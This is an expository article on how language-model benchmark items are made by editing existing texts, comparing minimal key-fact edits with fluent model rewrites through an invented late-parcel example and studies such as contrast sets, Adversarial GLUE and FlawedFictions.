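# Minimal edits and fluent rewrites in adversarial test data for language models

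## How test items are made by editing existing texts

A benchmark for language models is a collection of test items. A typical item has a text, a question about the text, and a label, which is the answer counted as correct. Test makers write some items from scratch. They make many others by changing one statement, called the key fact, in an existing text such as a news report, a contract or a short story.

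A minimal edit changes only the key fact in a text. In a fluent rewrite, a language model also rewrites the surrounding text to fit the changed fact. Minimal edits let the test maker control what changes, but they leave some of the texts contradicting themselves. Fluent rewrites read naturally, but the language model may alter something the correct answer depends on, which would make the label wrong.

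### Why test makers edit texts

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, distinguish two ways this happens. The model may have memorised the item during training, or it may solve the item from a superficial cue in the wording (a shortcut).

Shortcuts often get into tests through the habits of the people who write the items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) give the example of SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows. A model can therefore gain points on SNLI by ruling out "follows" whenever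 one of these words appears, without learning anything about inference. In DROP, a set of questions about quantities in Wikipedia paragraphs, the most frequent answer to "How many" questions is 2.

Editing helps with both problems. If the test maker changes a fact so that a different answer becomes correct, a model that recalls the old answer gets the new item wrong, and so does a model that relies on a cue the edit left in place. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this to grade-school maths problems in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. In a label-changing edit, they change exactly one number so that the old solution no longer holds, and count how often a model still gives the old answer. In a label-preserving edit, they paraphrase and reorder the problem but keep all its numbers, so the old answer is still correct. The new wording may cause a model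 that has memorised the original to fail, but should not affect one that works out the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis make cruder edits, deleting every noun or shuffling the words. A model that still answers correctly when a human reader could not follow the text is probably not doing the task as intended.

Cost is another reason to edit existing items. Once a benchmark has leaked into training data, the usual response is to retire it and build another. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this costly and unsustainable, and edits the old items instead. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about fixed test sets in general, and adds that models soon reach the maximum score on them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) observes that writing new items by hand takes creativity and effort, and that the resulting items often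 cover a narrow range of cases. A rule for altering existing items is harder to devise, but it then yields many items at once. Language models now produce both questions and edits for a fraction of what crowd workers charge, according to *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), though people may still have to review the output over several rounds.

Some tests have hardly any source of items other than editing existing texts. An organisation's rulebook may well contradict itself, but nobody has marked where. To test whether such conflicts can be detected, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote their own in *CLASH*. They picked a clause that lays down an enforceable rule and drafted a second clause that conflicts with it, for instance by shifting a deadline, changing a required value or giving final approval to a different official.

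### A parcel that arrives late

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Take this delivery report:

> The parcel was due by Friday 7 March. The courier delivered it on Tuesday 4 March, three days early, and the customer signed for it at the door.

The question is whether the parcel was late, and the label is "no". A test maker now wants a version with the label "yes". The key fact is the delivery date, so the test maker moves it to 10 March and touches nothing else:

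> The parcel was due by Friday 7 March. The courier delivered it on Monday 10 March, three days early, and the customer signed for it at the door.

The phrase "three days early" is a dependent statement, meaning a statement elsewhere in the text that is true or sensible only if the key fact holds. It fitted 4 March and it does not fit 10 March. (The weekday depends on the date too. Had the test maker changed only the numeral, the report would have a "Tuesday 10 March" in a year when that day is a Monday.)

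There is a good case for keeping the label "yes", since the text gives both dates and the tenth comes after the seventh. But a reader could also conclude that the report's writer knew whether the parcel was early and mistyped the date, which would make "no" defensible. The most careful reader would answer that the report contradicts itself, but would get no credit if the test accepts only "yes" and "no".

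So the test maker tries a fluent rewrite and instructs a language model to make the rest of the report fit the new date. The hope is that "three days early" will become "three days late", which would settle the matter in favour of "yes". Unfortunately there is more than one way to make the report coherent. The language model may keep the phrase and repair the deadline:

> The parcel was due by Friday 7 March, but the sender had extended the deadline to Thursday 13 March. The courier delivered it on Monday 10 March, three days early, and the customer signed for it at the door.

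This version is consistent, and the parcel is on time again. The correct answer is therefore "no", but the answer in the test's key is still "yes". As a result, a model that reads the whole report is marked wrong, while one that skips the extension and compares 10 March with 7 March is marked correct.

A rewrite can change what an item measures even if it keeps the label. If the language model drops "three days early", the answer is "yes" and the report doesn't contradict itself, but the model under test now has to compare two dates, whereas the original report stated the answer directly. If the language model changes the phrase to "three days late", the report states the answer directly again.

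Some edits avoid this problem. Gill and colleagues discuss a sentence about a man who lost nearly all his possessions in a fire, except for a guitar and a car. Moving the guitar to the list of losses reverses the answer to whether he could still use it, and nothing else in the sentence conflicts with the change. They require such an edit to be minimal, change the answer, and keep the text fluent, and this one does all three. In the parcel report, changing only the date leaves a text that doesn't make sense, because another statement depends on the date.

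Longer texts tend to have more details that depend on one another. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) point out in *Finding Flawed Fictions* that changing a character's nationality in a story may require changing the character's name as well. Everyday policies also contain cases like the extended deadline. According to Sami and colleagues, policies often put a general rule in one clause and the exception in the next, so two rules that seem to conflict no longer do once a reader sees the exception.

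### Three kinds of test

How much harm a leftover contradiction does, or a helpful repair, depends on what the model has to do with the text.

Often the model must answer from the edited text, so the label should match the new fact. Fang and colleagues build such items from questions about long documents. They find the passage that supports the answer and have a language model rewrite it to contradict what models are likely to have memorised (in their illustration, Dubai becomes Mars), so that an answer recalled from memory is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues make a much smaller change. They take two questions about the population of England that mean the same thing, replace England with Turkey in one of them, and expect a model to label the questions as non-duplicates.

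Such items must be valid, meaning that the edited item has the label the test assigns to it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) say that a human reader should judge the assigned answer correct given the altered text. Both versions of the parcel report can fail this standard, because the minimal edit may leave the reader unsure and the version with the extended deadline makes the reader sure of the other answer.

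If the task is to detect that a text contradicts itself, however, the report with its stray "three days early" is a valid item as it stands, with the label "contradictory". Changing the phrase to "three days late" would make the report coherent and ruin the item, because there would be no contradiction to detect.

A test maker still has to decide what counts as a contradiction. For stories, Ahuja and colleagues define a continuity error as a statement whose negation follows from everything else true in the story, combined with the reader's ordinary knowledge of the world where needed. For rules, Sami and colleagues count two clauses as contradictory only if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. By this definition, a strict leave policy for temporary staff does not conflict with a looser one for faculty, because no employee falls under both.

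Makers of contradiction tests use language models to write test items, but they have to stop the model from explaining the contradiction away. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) plants contradictions in legal documents in three steps. A language model picks out a specific, factual sentence, writes a direct contradiction of it without hedging words such as "however" and "may", and then blends the new statement into the document so that tone and style match. The rule against hedging matters because a "however" can turn a contradiction into an exception.

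Ahuja and colleagues have a model rewrite a story with one early fact negated. The model can smooth the text freely, because they create the flaw afterwards by joining the rewritten later acts to the original opening. Each part is coherent on its own, and the contradiction is between them. Sometimes the rewritten acts are compatible with the original fact, so there is no flaw. A model-based filter and then human readers remove those stories.

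A test maker may also want to know whether a model's answer stays the same after an irrelevant change. In the parcel report, that could mean giving the customer a name or having the courier leave by bicycle. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test. They swap one place name for another in a tweet to an airline, or introduce a typo, and the model should still assign the tweet the same sentiment. Jia and Liang add a whole sentence. To a paragraph about quarterbacks in the Super Bowl, they add a sentence about a different quarterback in a made-up "Champ Bowl". The question asks who played in a certain Super Bowl at the age of 38, and the correct answer doesn't change. They put the new sentence at the end because in the middle it might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

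When an edit should leave the correct answer unchanged, small edits are fairly safe as long as the detail changed is irrelevant. Rewording a whole passage is riskier because any shift in the correct answer makes the test item wrong. For example, if a language model changes "due by Friday 7 March" to "expected around 7 March", it is no longer clear what counts as late. Jia and Liang decided against paraphrase largely for this reason, noting that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. But testing whether a model can handle new wording requires rewording the text, not just changing one fact.

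### What "adversarial" covers

Researchers call many of these tests "adversarial", and the word has at least two meanings. Sometimes it means that the test maker searched for items that a model fails. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses it for test sets made up of "examples that some target system gets wrong". Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, built one part of a Google benchmark this way. They put factual questions to five models with downloadable weights and kept only the questions that none of the five answered correctly.

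Other work uses "adversarial" to describe the intention behind an item. Zheng and colleagues apply the tag to items designed to cause a particular kind of failure, which can be written without running a model. They record separately how much reasoning an item takes, so an adversarial item can be tricky but require little reasoning.

Jia and Liang describe two procedures for adding a distracting sentence to a text. AddSent tries several human-approved sentences on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random, without using the model. Gardner and colleagues follow a narrower usage of "adversarial", in which an adversarial example changes the model's answer while the correct label stays the same. Under that definition, an edit that changes the label is not adversarial, however hard the resulting item is.

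As Bowman argues, if a model makes any errors, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, and that score is almost no evidence of what the model can do. Someone could also assemble a test on which a careful human reader scores zero, because some labels rest on judgement calls.

Searching edited texts for items that a model fails can also collect mislabelled items along with the difficult ones, so someone has to check the labels afterwards. Suppose a test maker generates a thousand parcel reports by fluent rewriting and keeps those where a strong model's answer differs from the recorded one. The report with the extended deadline is kept, because the model correctly answers "no" and the recorded answer is "yes". Cheng and colleagues had three people verify each question and answer that passed their filter.

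## The case for changing only the key fact

The main argument for minimal edits is that, as in any controlled experiment, changing one thing shows what caused a different result. Suppose a model answers "no" to the original parcel report and "yes" to an edited one. If the test maker changed only the delivery date, that change caused the different answer, but if they also changed the deadline and the phrase "three days early", nobody can tell which change was responsible.

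In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton put the argument in causal terms. If most reviews of horror films in a collection are negative, the word "horror" predicts a negative label, as "dreadful" does. The usual statistical methods treat both words simply as good predictors. Kaushik and colleagues tell them apart by intervening, since changing the genre leaves the review negative and removing the criticism does not. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews until the opposite label applied, keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They compare the last instruction to a "least action principle".

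Gardner and colleagues add a reason for keeping the change small. They write that an edit should "preserve whatever lexical/syntactic artifacts are present in the original example" and still change the correct answer. The old cues then point to the wrong answer. Rewriting the whole review might replace those cues, and a model that depends on them could get the new item right by luck.

They also give a geometric argument, in which every possible text is a point in a space and the correct answers divide that space into regions. Ordinary test items are scattered across the space with gaps between them, so a model that only roughly approximates the border between regions can still get most of them right. Items just on either side of the border are harder to get right by accident. In the parcel example, deliveries on 7 March and 8 March are a better test of whether a model compares the date with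 the deadline than deliveries on 1 March and 30 March.

### How experts write a contrast set

A contrast set is a test item together with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and in most cases the people who had built the dataset did the writing. They recommend listing the abilities the dataset is meant to test, drawing items from its test set, and altering each one to target an ability on the list. Writers do not consult a model during this process, because those who see a model's answers come to target that model's particular weaknesses.

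One of the ten datasets, MATRES, is about the order of events in news articles. It contains the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." The task is to say whether "followed" happened before or after "picked", and the correct answer is "after". One altered version moves the "once" clause to the front, which leaves the answer unchanged. Another replaces "once" with "before", which changes the answer to "before".

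A model that always puts events in the order in which the sentence mentions them gets the original wrong and both altered versions right. A model that always answers "after" gets the original and the reordered version right and the third version wrong. Each scores two out of three without using the meanings of "once" and "before".

Some of these edits change a single key fact. Questions in DROP, the dataset of questions about quantities, are often about which of two events in a war came first, and one of the edits swaps the dates of the two events. Other edits change more. To turn a negative film review into a positive one, the writers replaced several criticisms with praise, because changing just one would have left the review contradictory. Their rule for reviews was that the text had to remain coherent and factually consistent, and Kaushik and colleagues also required coherence. Both groups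 therefore argue for the smallest change that leaves a sound text, which rules out leaving "three days early" in a report about a late parcel. An edit can change the key fact alone only if nothing else in the text depends on it.

A text may also allow many different small edits. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared which words they changed. The two workers' changes overlapped at only about a quarter of the positions that either had changed. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks and 16% for the longest reviews, so the choice of edit in a long text depends a good deal on who makes it.

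Most items took the experts between one and three minutes, or roughly a working week for a thousand. The exception was a test of grammatical analysis, at 10 to 15 minutes per item. Only a small fraction of its sentences could take the intended change at all, and the writers had to find a new phrase that sounded natural without forcing changes elsewhere. Gardner and colleagues advised against automating the work, because a program that can move an item across the border usually has to be able to do the task already. (They wrote this before language models began producing contrast sets themselves.)

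### Scoring by consistency

Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every version correctly, including the original. Both crude models above have 67% accuracy on the Collins sentence but fail the set.

If a model answers each item correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it passes a set of *k* versions with probability *pᵏ*. With sets of four versions, a model with 90% accuracy passes 66% of sets (0.9⁴ = 0.656), and a model with 80% accuracy passes 41%. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions gives 50% accuracy and passes 6% of sets.

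Real errors are rarely independent. A model with 90% accuracy on sets of four can have a consistency as low as 60%, if no set contains more than one error, or as high as 90%, if its errors come four to a set. Gardner and colleagues' sets for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, had about six versions on average, and the model they tested was right on 71% of the altered items. If its errors had been independent and the sets equal in size, it would have passed about one set in six. It passed 59%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of the sets. Consistency figures from different tests are not directly comparable, because they depend on how errors cluster and because larger sets are harder to pass.

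### The results in 2020

On each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested one strong model of the time, such as BERT or RoBERTa. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now of historical interest. The score fell most on the DROP dataset, from 79.9 to 54.2 on a scale that gives partial credit, and consistency was 39%.

A drop like this could mean that the edited items were harder or had wrong labels. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their edited counterparts from each of four datasets. No one answered items they had written themselves.

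| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (is an argument for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (whom does a pronoun refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (apply a stated cause to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

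On three of the datasets, people did almost as well on the edited items as on the originals, which is good evidence that the labels were right. The evidence is less clear for Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1.

The grammar test is the best example of tracing an error to its cause. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, it modifies "demanded". The program got both versions right in only 17.3% of the pairs. Its answers apparently depended on the words "demanded talks with" and not on what came next. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test set would ever have exposed this, because the same three words hardly ever occur twice.

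Kaushik and colleagues found a similar drop with a small neural network trained on the original film reviews. Its accuracy was 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on revised ones. A network trained only on revised reviews showed the opposite pattern, scoring 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. One would expect this if the edits reversed the labels but left the cues in place, because "horror" would then predict a positive review among the revised reviews. Training on both kinds brought accuracy to 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revised reviews.

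However, people may also disagree about items close to the border. Chen and Palmer (2022), in *Contrast Sets for Stativity of English Verbs in Context*, edited nearly 300 clauses so that the main verb changed from describing an event to describing a state, or the reverse. For example, "Mary ran the Buenos Aires Marathon" became a sentence saying that she was a participant in it. A model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 52.7%. But human annotators agree on only 79% to 82% of ordinary clauses in this task, so some of the new labels are probably open to dispute, unlike a label that depends on whether 8 March comes after 7 March.

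Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but passing one doesn't show that the boundary is right, because nobody can write every possible version of an item.

### Does a small edit keep the label known?

Defenders of small edits often assume that whoever makes the edit knows the new correct answer. This holds fairly well when people write the edits and check them. Kaushik and colleagues read every revised review and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment hadn't changed or because the text was spam. For sentence pairs from SNLI, which has three labels, they had three other workers vote on each new label. They kept a pair only if it had valid revisions for both of the other labels, which removed about 9% of the data.

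Programs that swap words automatically do much worse. Most look for a substitution that makes a model fail but is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, such as a near-synonym. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to a well-known set of language tasks, and for most of the automatic methods they discarded around 90% of the results. They report that these examples changed the original meaning or misled human readers as well as models.

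Their breakdown of the word-swapping methods shows that people never saw most of the discarded examples. For sentences from film reviews, automatic filters removed 62% because the edit fooled one model but not two others, and another 16% because it changed too many words. Five annotators checked each of the remaining 22%. Another 8% of the original total was discarded because fewer than four annotators agreed, and 4% because the majority chose a different label. The 90% figure is therefore not the rate of invalid edits. Of the examples that annotators checked, between 53% and 71% failed, depending on the task, still a very high rate for edits that had already passed a limit on how many words they could change.

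Even then, at least one doubtful item seems to have survived. Two questions were labelled as having different meanings because one asked about learning martial arts at 26 and the other at 24. An automatic paraphrase changed the 26 to 24, but the label did not change.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge whether short reviews were positive or negative. Nine word-swapping programs had altered some of the reviews. People gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. The first figure is the baseline, since people sometimes disagree with the recorded label even when the text is unchanged. Results varied widely by program, from 87.5% for the best to 55.4% for the two worst, which is not much better than guessing.

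Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether people still gave the original label. This counts against the idea that an edit is safe because it is small. Replacing the one word that expresses the judgement can reverse a review, and replacing ten others may make it clumsy without changing its verdict. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words, though, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

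In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers, instead of programs, try to fool a model by editing film reviews. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. They had to keep the meaning, and after every change they saw how the model's prediction had changed. They fooled the model in about half of the 170 reviews. Other people then rated the results, and only 58% of the successful edits had kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones.

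The same workers made both groups of edits under the same instructions, so the gap probably comes from selecting the edits that fooled the model. In many of these cases the model was right and the recorded label was wrong, as with the extended deadline in the parcel report. Mozes and colleagues also tried the task with language-processing researchers, who fooled the model less often than the crowd workers, perhaps because they were stricter about keeping the meaning.

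The automatic programs did better than the crowd workers here, with 82% to 93% of their successful edits keeping the sentiment. Some of the same programs did worse in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The two studies measured agreement differently, but the length of the texts may also matter. In one example from Mozes and colleagues, a program replaced "dullest" with "neatest", so that the sentence praised the film. Raters still judged the review very negative, presumably because the rest of it was. This redundancy helps edits that are meant to preserve the label, but it hinders edits that are meant to change it, as "three days early" does in the parcel report.

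These audits show that a small edit can still be invalid, but they don't show that expert contrast sets are unreliable. An expert chooses the new answer first, then makes the change that produces it, without looking at what a model does. The word-swapping programs have no comparable understanding of the text. They choose edits using measures such as the similarity between two words, and keep the ones a model fails on. They also try to leave the label unchanged, while the expert tries to change it. Keeping an edit small controls what differs between two texts, but someone still has to read the result to know its correct answer, even when a script replaces only one date in each of ten thousand reports.

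### Edits that the context rules out

Sometimes the rest of the text makes even a one-word change impossible. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether an emergency patient's gender affects how urgent language models rate the case. They wrote 9,368 short case descriptions from hospital records, each giving the patient's age, gender, complaint, vital signs, history and medications. They made a second version of each with the other gender and a matching first name, and left the clinical details alone. The urgency should stay the same, so this is a label-preserving edit.

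They made no second version of 22 descriptions because the complaint, such as pregnancy or a prostate disorder, was tied to one sex and the swap would have been clinically implausible. For the same reason, they had already removed 4,577 obstetric cases, about 1% of the total, from the hospital records. The numbers are small, but keeping these cases would have produced pairs in which a model might reasonably answer differently or object that the description made no sense.

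The exclusion depends on the patient's complaint, and the medication list stays the same, so a woman who comes in with a broken wrist and takes a contraceptive pill would become a man who takes one. In other cases, the swap is plausible but may change the correct answer. Severe abdominal pain can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency, in a woman of 25 but not in a man of the same age. A higher urgency rating for the woman might then be good medicine rather than bias. A test maker needs to know the subject to find such cases.

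The audit also shows how far a different answer can be attributed to a single controlled change. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models, changed its urgency rating in 12.0% of the pairs when the gender and name changed together. When Young and Matthews replaced only the name, with another of the same gender and race, the rating still changed in 9.9% of cases. Most of the changes in the main test may therefore have little to do with gender. The direction of the changes is better evidence of a gender effect. When both gender and name changed, the model gave the less urgent rating to the female version 2.15 times as often as to the male version. When only the name changed, the rating shifted about equally often in both directions.

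If a model's answer changes after a minimal edit, the edit caused the change, but the model may be reacting to the new wording rather than the new fact. To tell which, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of edits that shouldn't matter, such as the name swap here, or with a paraphrase baseline, which is the rate at which a model's answers change when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

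## The case for rewriting the text around the changed fact

Most facts in a real text have other statements that depend on them, as the delivery date did in the parcel report. One sentence in a story from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, describes refugees walking under trees of "faded green and gold" on "a late October afternoon". If a test maker changed only "October" to "April", the trees would still have autumn leaves, which a writer who set the scene in April would not have described.

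This matters because a test score is supposed to predict how a model handles texts that people write. Those texts do contain contradictions, but seldom a single word that conflicts with everything around it. A model can also infer from the golden leaves that someone changed the month, and give whatever answer the change seems designed to produce. The model then gets credit for detecting the edit. Another model might understand a consistent April scene but do badly on this one because the contradiction confuses it.

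Models can register such a clash without mentioning it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them written by psychologists for research on reading. The two versions of each story differ in one passage. In the contradictory version of one story, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. Every model tested assigned the clashing sentence a lower probability than the same sentence in the coherent version, and a simple classifier could tell the versions apart with about 80% accuracy from the models' internal activity at that point. But when asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, four of the six models rated the contradictory stories less than one point lower on average. These models were fairly small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show that a clash changes a model's answers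 to other questions. It does show that a test maker can't assume a model has overlooked a contradiction because it doesn't mention one.

The most explicit argument against minimal edits is in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), which is about training data for judging whether reviews are positive or negative. Howard and colleagues call the results of small edits "often unrealistic" and lacking in linguistic diversity, and show that such edits can fail to change the label. One reviewer wrote that he unfortunately had to rent a games console to play a game, but couldn't wait to buy the game for another console. A program that swaps words for their opposites changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review as positive as before. Howard and colleagues' own program, which writes a new continuation that must reuse certain words from the original, ended the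 sentence with "can't recommend it" instead.

Howard and colleagues accept that their rewrites are further from the originals, and consider this a worthwhile trade-off. It probably is for training data, since adding their rewrites generally gave better results than adding either of two kinds of automatic minimal edit. But one rewrite turned a complaint about a film of *Wuthering Heights* into praise for the talents of Jean Renoir, a director the original sentence doesn't mention. That does no harm if the only label is "positive", but it would be a serious error in a test that asked who directed the film.

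### Counterfactual story rewriting

A good rewrite should therefore change everything that depends on the new fact and leave the rest alone. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues turned this into a task for language models in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019). In each five-sentence story, the first sentence sets up a premise, the second adds context, and the last three are the ending. Someone replaces the second sentence with one that contradicts it, and the model has to rewrite the ending to fit, changing as little as possible.

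The main example in "Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation" is a story about Pierre, who loves Halloween and decides to be a vampire, so he gets a black cape and white face paint. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, a brown sweater would suit the costume better than the cape, but he still loves Halloween.

Requiring few changes forces a model to separate the events that depend on the costume from those that would have happened anyway. Otherwise, it could produce any coherent ending without making this distinction. Qin and colleagues use the term "causal invariance" for the property of events that would happen with or without the change.

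The demand also helps a writer choose between several coherent repairs, which was the difficulty with the parcel report. In another story, Alec buys his daughter letter blocks, and she spells words with them. The replacement sentence says he can't afford new blocks. He could borrow some, or his daughter could take up drawing, but the crowd worker who rewrote the ending had him make the blocks himself, so that she could still spell words and most of the ending could stay.

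Qin and colleagues collected 29,849 rewritten endings from crowd workers in a dataset called TimeTravel, which researchers still use to train and test story-rewriting models, as in *DTO* (2026). They also tested 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, the leading text generators of the time. Crowd workers scored 100 endings from each version, and 100 written by people, from 1 to 3 on three questions. These are the scores for the medium-sized GPT-2:

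| Ending written by | Fits the premise | Keeps to the original plot | Respects the changed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 2.44 | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| GPT-2 trained on similar stories | 2.58 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| GPT-2 trained on human rewrites | 2.75 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| People | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.52 |

No model kept the plot and respected the change as people did. In one story, Rob trips over another player in a football match, apologises, and goes on to play the best game of his life. In the changed version, he has left school and is learning the guitar. GPT-2 without further training, which was not given the original ending, had him touring with a band. This fits the guitar but has nothing to do with the original plot. The version trained on human rewrites was given the original ending and mostly copied it, writing that Rob "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the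 song" and went on to play the best song of his life.

Counting changes is a poor way to detect this kind of failure. On a standard measure of word overlap with human-written endings, the models trained on human rewrites scored between 77 and 80, while endings written by people scored 65. A good ending keeps most of the original text, so a model that copies nearly all of it gets a high score. Across 800 endings, those with higher overlap tended to be rated slightly lower for consistency with the changed event.

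Today's large models write far better than GPT-2, but *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) found that the task is still hard for small ones. In its experiments, neither showing a model examples nor ordinary fine-tuning produced logical stories, although reinforcement learning helped models with seven or eight billion parameters.

### Making a plot hole from a coherent rewrite

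Ahuja and colleagues use the same kind of rewriting to create their contradictory stories. The full procedure, FlawedFictionsMaker, has six steps:

1. GPT-4o divides a human-written story into three acts by copying out the first line of each.
2. GPT-4o lists the facts established in the first act, with an opposite for each. It then rates from 1 to 4 how much of the later acts would change if the opposite were true. The researchers keep only facts rated 2 or 3, since reversing a 1 has no effect on the later acts and reversing a 4 changes the entire story.
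3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites all three acts as if the opposite were true. Its instructions are to choose the version that needs the fewest changes, to imply the new fact instead of bluntly negating the old one, and to mark every altered line.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. They discard stories in which a later act came back unchanged, and those with more than five changes. GPT-4o then reads each remaining story with the altered lines marked and judges, five times over, whether those lines introduce a contradiction. The story stays if it says yes at least four times.
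6. At least three people read the story along with the proposed error, and a majority must agree that the error is real.

The refugee story went through this procedure. The rewritten lines in its later acts mention "morning mist", "blooming branches" and "crisp morning air". These details agree with one another, so the complete rewrite should be labeled "sound". The contradiction appears only when the researchers put the October afternoon back at the beginning, so the joining step makes the label "flawed" correct.

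The resulting contradiction is subtler than one made by a minimal edit. Changing "October" to "April" would make a single word inconsistent with the text around it. In the joined story, several later details agree with one another and contradict the opening, but none of them names a month. To notice the problem, a reader has to remember that it was October and know that trees don't blossom then. Ahuja and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that negated a randomly chosen statement, and they say that doing so may not produce a plot hole.

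They also tested whether comparing sentences two at a time would be enough to find the flaws, using an entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies or contradicts another. The model flagged a contradiction in every flawed story, but also in nearly all the sound ones, and it picked out the right sentences in only 2% of the flawed stories. Many sentences look contradictory in isolation but make sense in context.

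Even here, Ahuja and colleagues allow at most five changes, because each further edit gives the language model another chance to make a mistake about what follows from the new fact. The drawback is that the argument for rewriting is strongest for facts on which many other statements depend, and those facts are the most likely to need more than five changes. In the published examples, the reversed facts are fairly incidental, such as the time of year or whether some girls left a house.

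People checked roughly 300 stories that had passed the automatic filter and accepted about 70% of them. The rest did not contain a contradiction that most readers would accept, and without the human check they would have entered the test with the wrong label. The checking cost about $6,500 for 19 annotators and some 350 stories. The finished benchmark, FlawedFictions, has 414 items with an average length of 731 words. Half are the 207 accepted stories, and the other half are unaltered original stories.

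### How well models find the flaws

Models had to decide whether each story contained a continuity error. On a stricter measure, a model that found an error also had to quote at least one sentence that introduced it and at least one that it contradicted. For a story without an error, answering "no error" was enough, so a model that always gives this answer scores about 50% on both measures.

Ahuja and colleagues also made a set of longer stories from fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, with 97 flawed stories and 103 originals. The table gives percentages for both sets.

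| | Short stories, verdict | Short stories, verdict and sentences | Long stories, verdict | Long stories, verdict and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 57 | 35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (extended thinking) | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
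| People | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the human result is less dated. Nine students of English each read some of a sample of 50 short stories, and they found only 64% of the flaws. This supports the method, because it means the rewritten passages are natural enough for careful readers to miss a contradiction that other readers agree is there once someone points it out.

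People rarely flagged sound stories, and 84% of the stories they flagged were flawed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the flaws (83%), but more than a quarter of the stories it flagged were sound. For example, it treated a character's bluff as a contradiction or miscounted the characters who were still alive.

Unaltered stories can contain errors too, and a few of the models' apparent false alarms were correct. Human checkers agreed with 8 of the 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported in unaltered stories, and with 4 of the 17 that o3-mini reported. Ahuja and colleagues removed those stories before calculating the final scores.

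The drop on long stories is large, but length may not be the only cause. The long set contains only fairy tales, and the paper's lead author checked about two-thirds of the candidates alone, so its labels had less scrutiny. Better evidence for the effect of length comes from the short set, where 13 of 14 models did worse as stories got longer, though the correlations were weak, between −0.1 and −0.2.

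More recently, *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reported that when a model reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words and lists its contradictions, the number it finds grows far more slowly than the story does. Listing every error is a different task from finding one. But if models overlook contradictions in long texts, a test maker can't rely on a model to confirm that a long rewrite is coherent.

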